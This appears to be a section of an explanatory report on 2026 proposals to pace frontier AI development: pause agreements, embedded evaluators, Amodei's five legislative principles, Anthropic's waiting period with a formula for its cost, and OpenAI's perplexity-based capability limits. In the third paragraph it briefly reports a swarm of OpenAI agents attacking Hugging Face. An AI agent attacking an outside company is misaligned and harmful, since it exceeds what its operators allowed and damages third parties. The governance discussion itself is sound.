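### Calls to slow automated AI development

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

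An open letter in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the phrase to mean moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to know when training runs happen, how much computing power they use and what the resulting models can do, but the models' exact layer sizes would matter much less.

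Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He argued for acting then because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He did not propose to stop training. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

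Companies then took some voluntary steps. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its strongest models in September, and Anthropic admitted METR's team in October. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Waiting periods and capability limits

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

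1. Companies would assess risks when they start to train a new leading model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training, release or internal use.
3. Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later ones, except for safety work.
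5. Regulators could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic itself adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

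The waiting period restricts which model does the research, not what that model may read. Older agents can continue to work with all the same code and records, so the delay costs less research time than its length suggests. If a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of *w* days costs

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. With *s* = 1.5, a 14-day wait costs less than five days, and a 90-day wait costs 30. A longer wait could also keep agents a generation or more behind. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the rule had applied to all of them, then after a 90-day wait the company might have been allowed to use July's model for this research only when October's was ready.

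The exemption for safety work will be difficult to apply. Better evaluation software, for instance, can help researchers find dangerous behaviour and choose which training method improves a model most. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run. METR's embedded team could check both the classification and the date if Anthropic gives it the relevant schedules and work records, but the public would still depend on METR's account.

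OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity. This is another way to express the average loss:

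$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{loss}}$$

*microgpt*'s final loss of 2.37 gives a perplexity of about 10.7. A lower number means better predictions.

OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures even though they are commercially sensitive. The figures would show competitors how well its training works without describing the architecture or recipe. But companies split text into tokens differently and test on different material, so their figures are hard to compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that this is a problem and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because its internal code produces them.

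Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard, but Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should enforce limits. Amodei wants a law and an agency with the power to block a model, while OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that developers agree on together and doesn't specify who would check them. At the start of December, Anthropic's waiting period was still a voluntary experiment, and Amodei had not proposed values for the capability thresholds.
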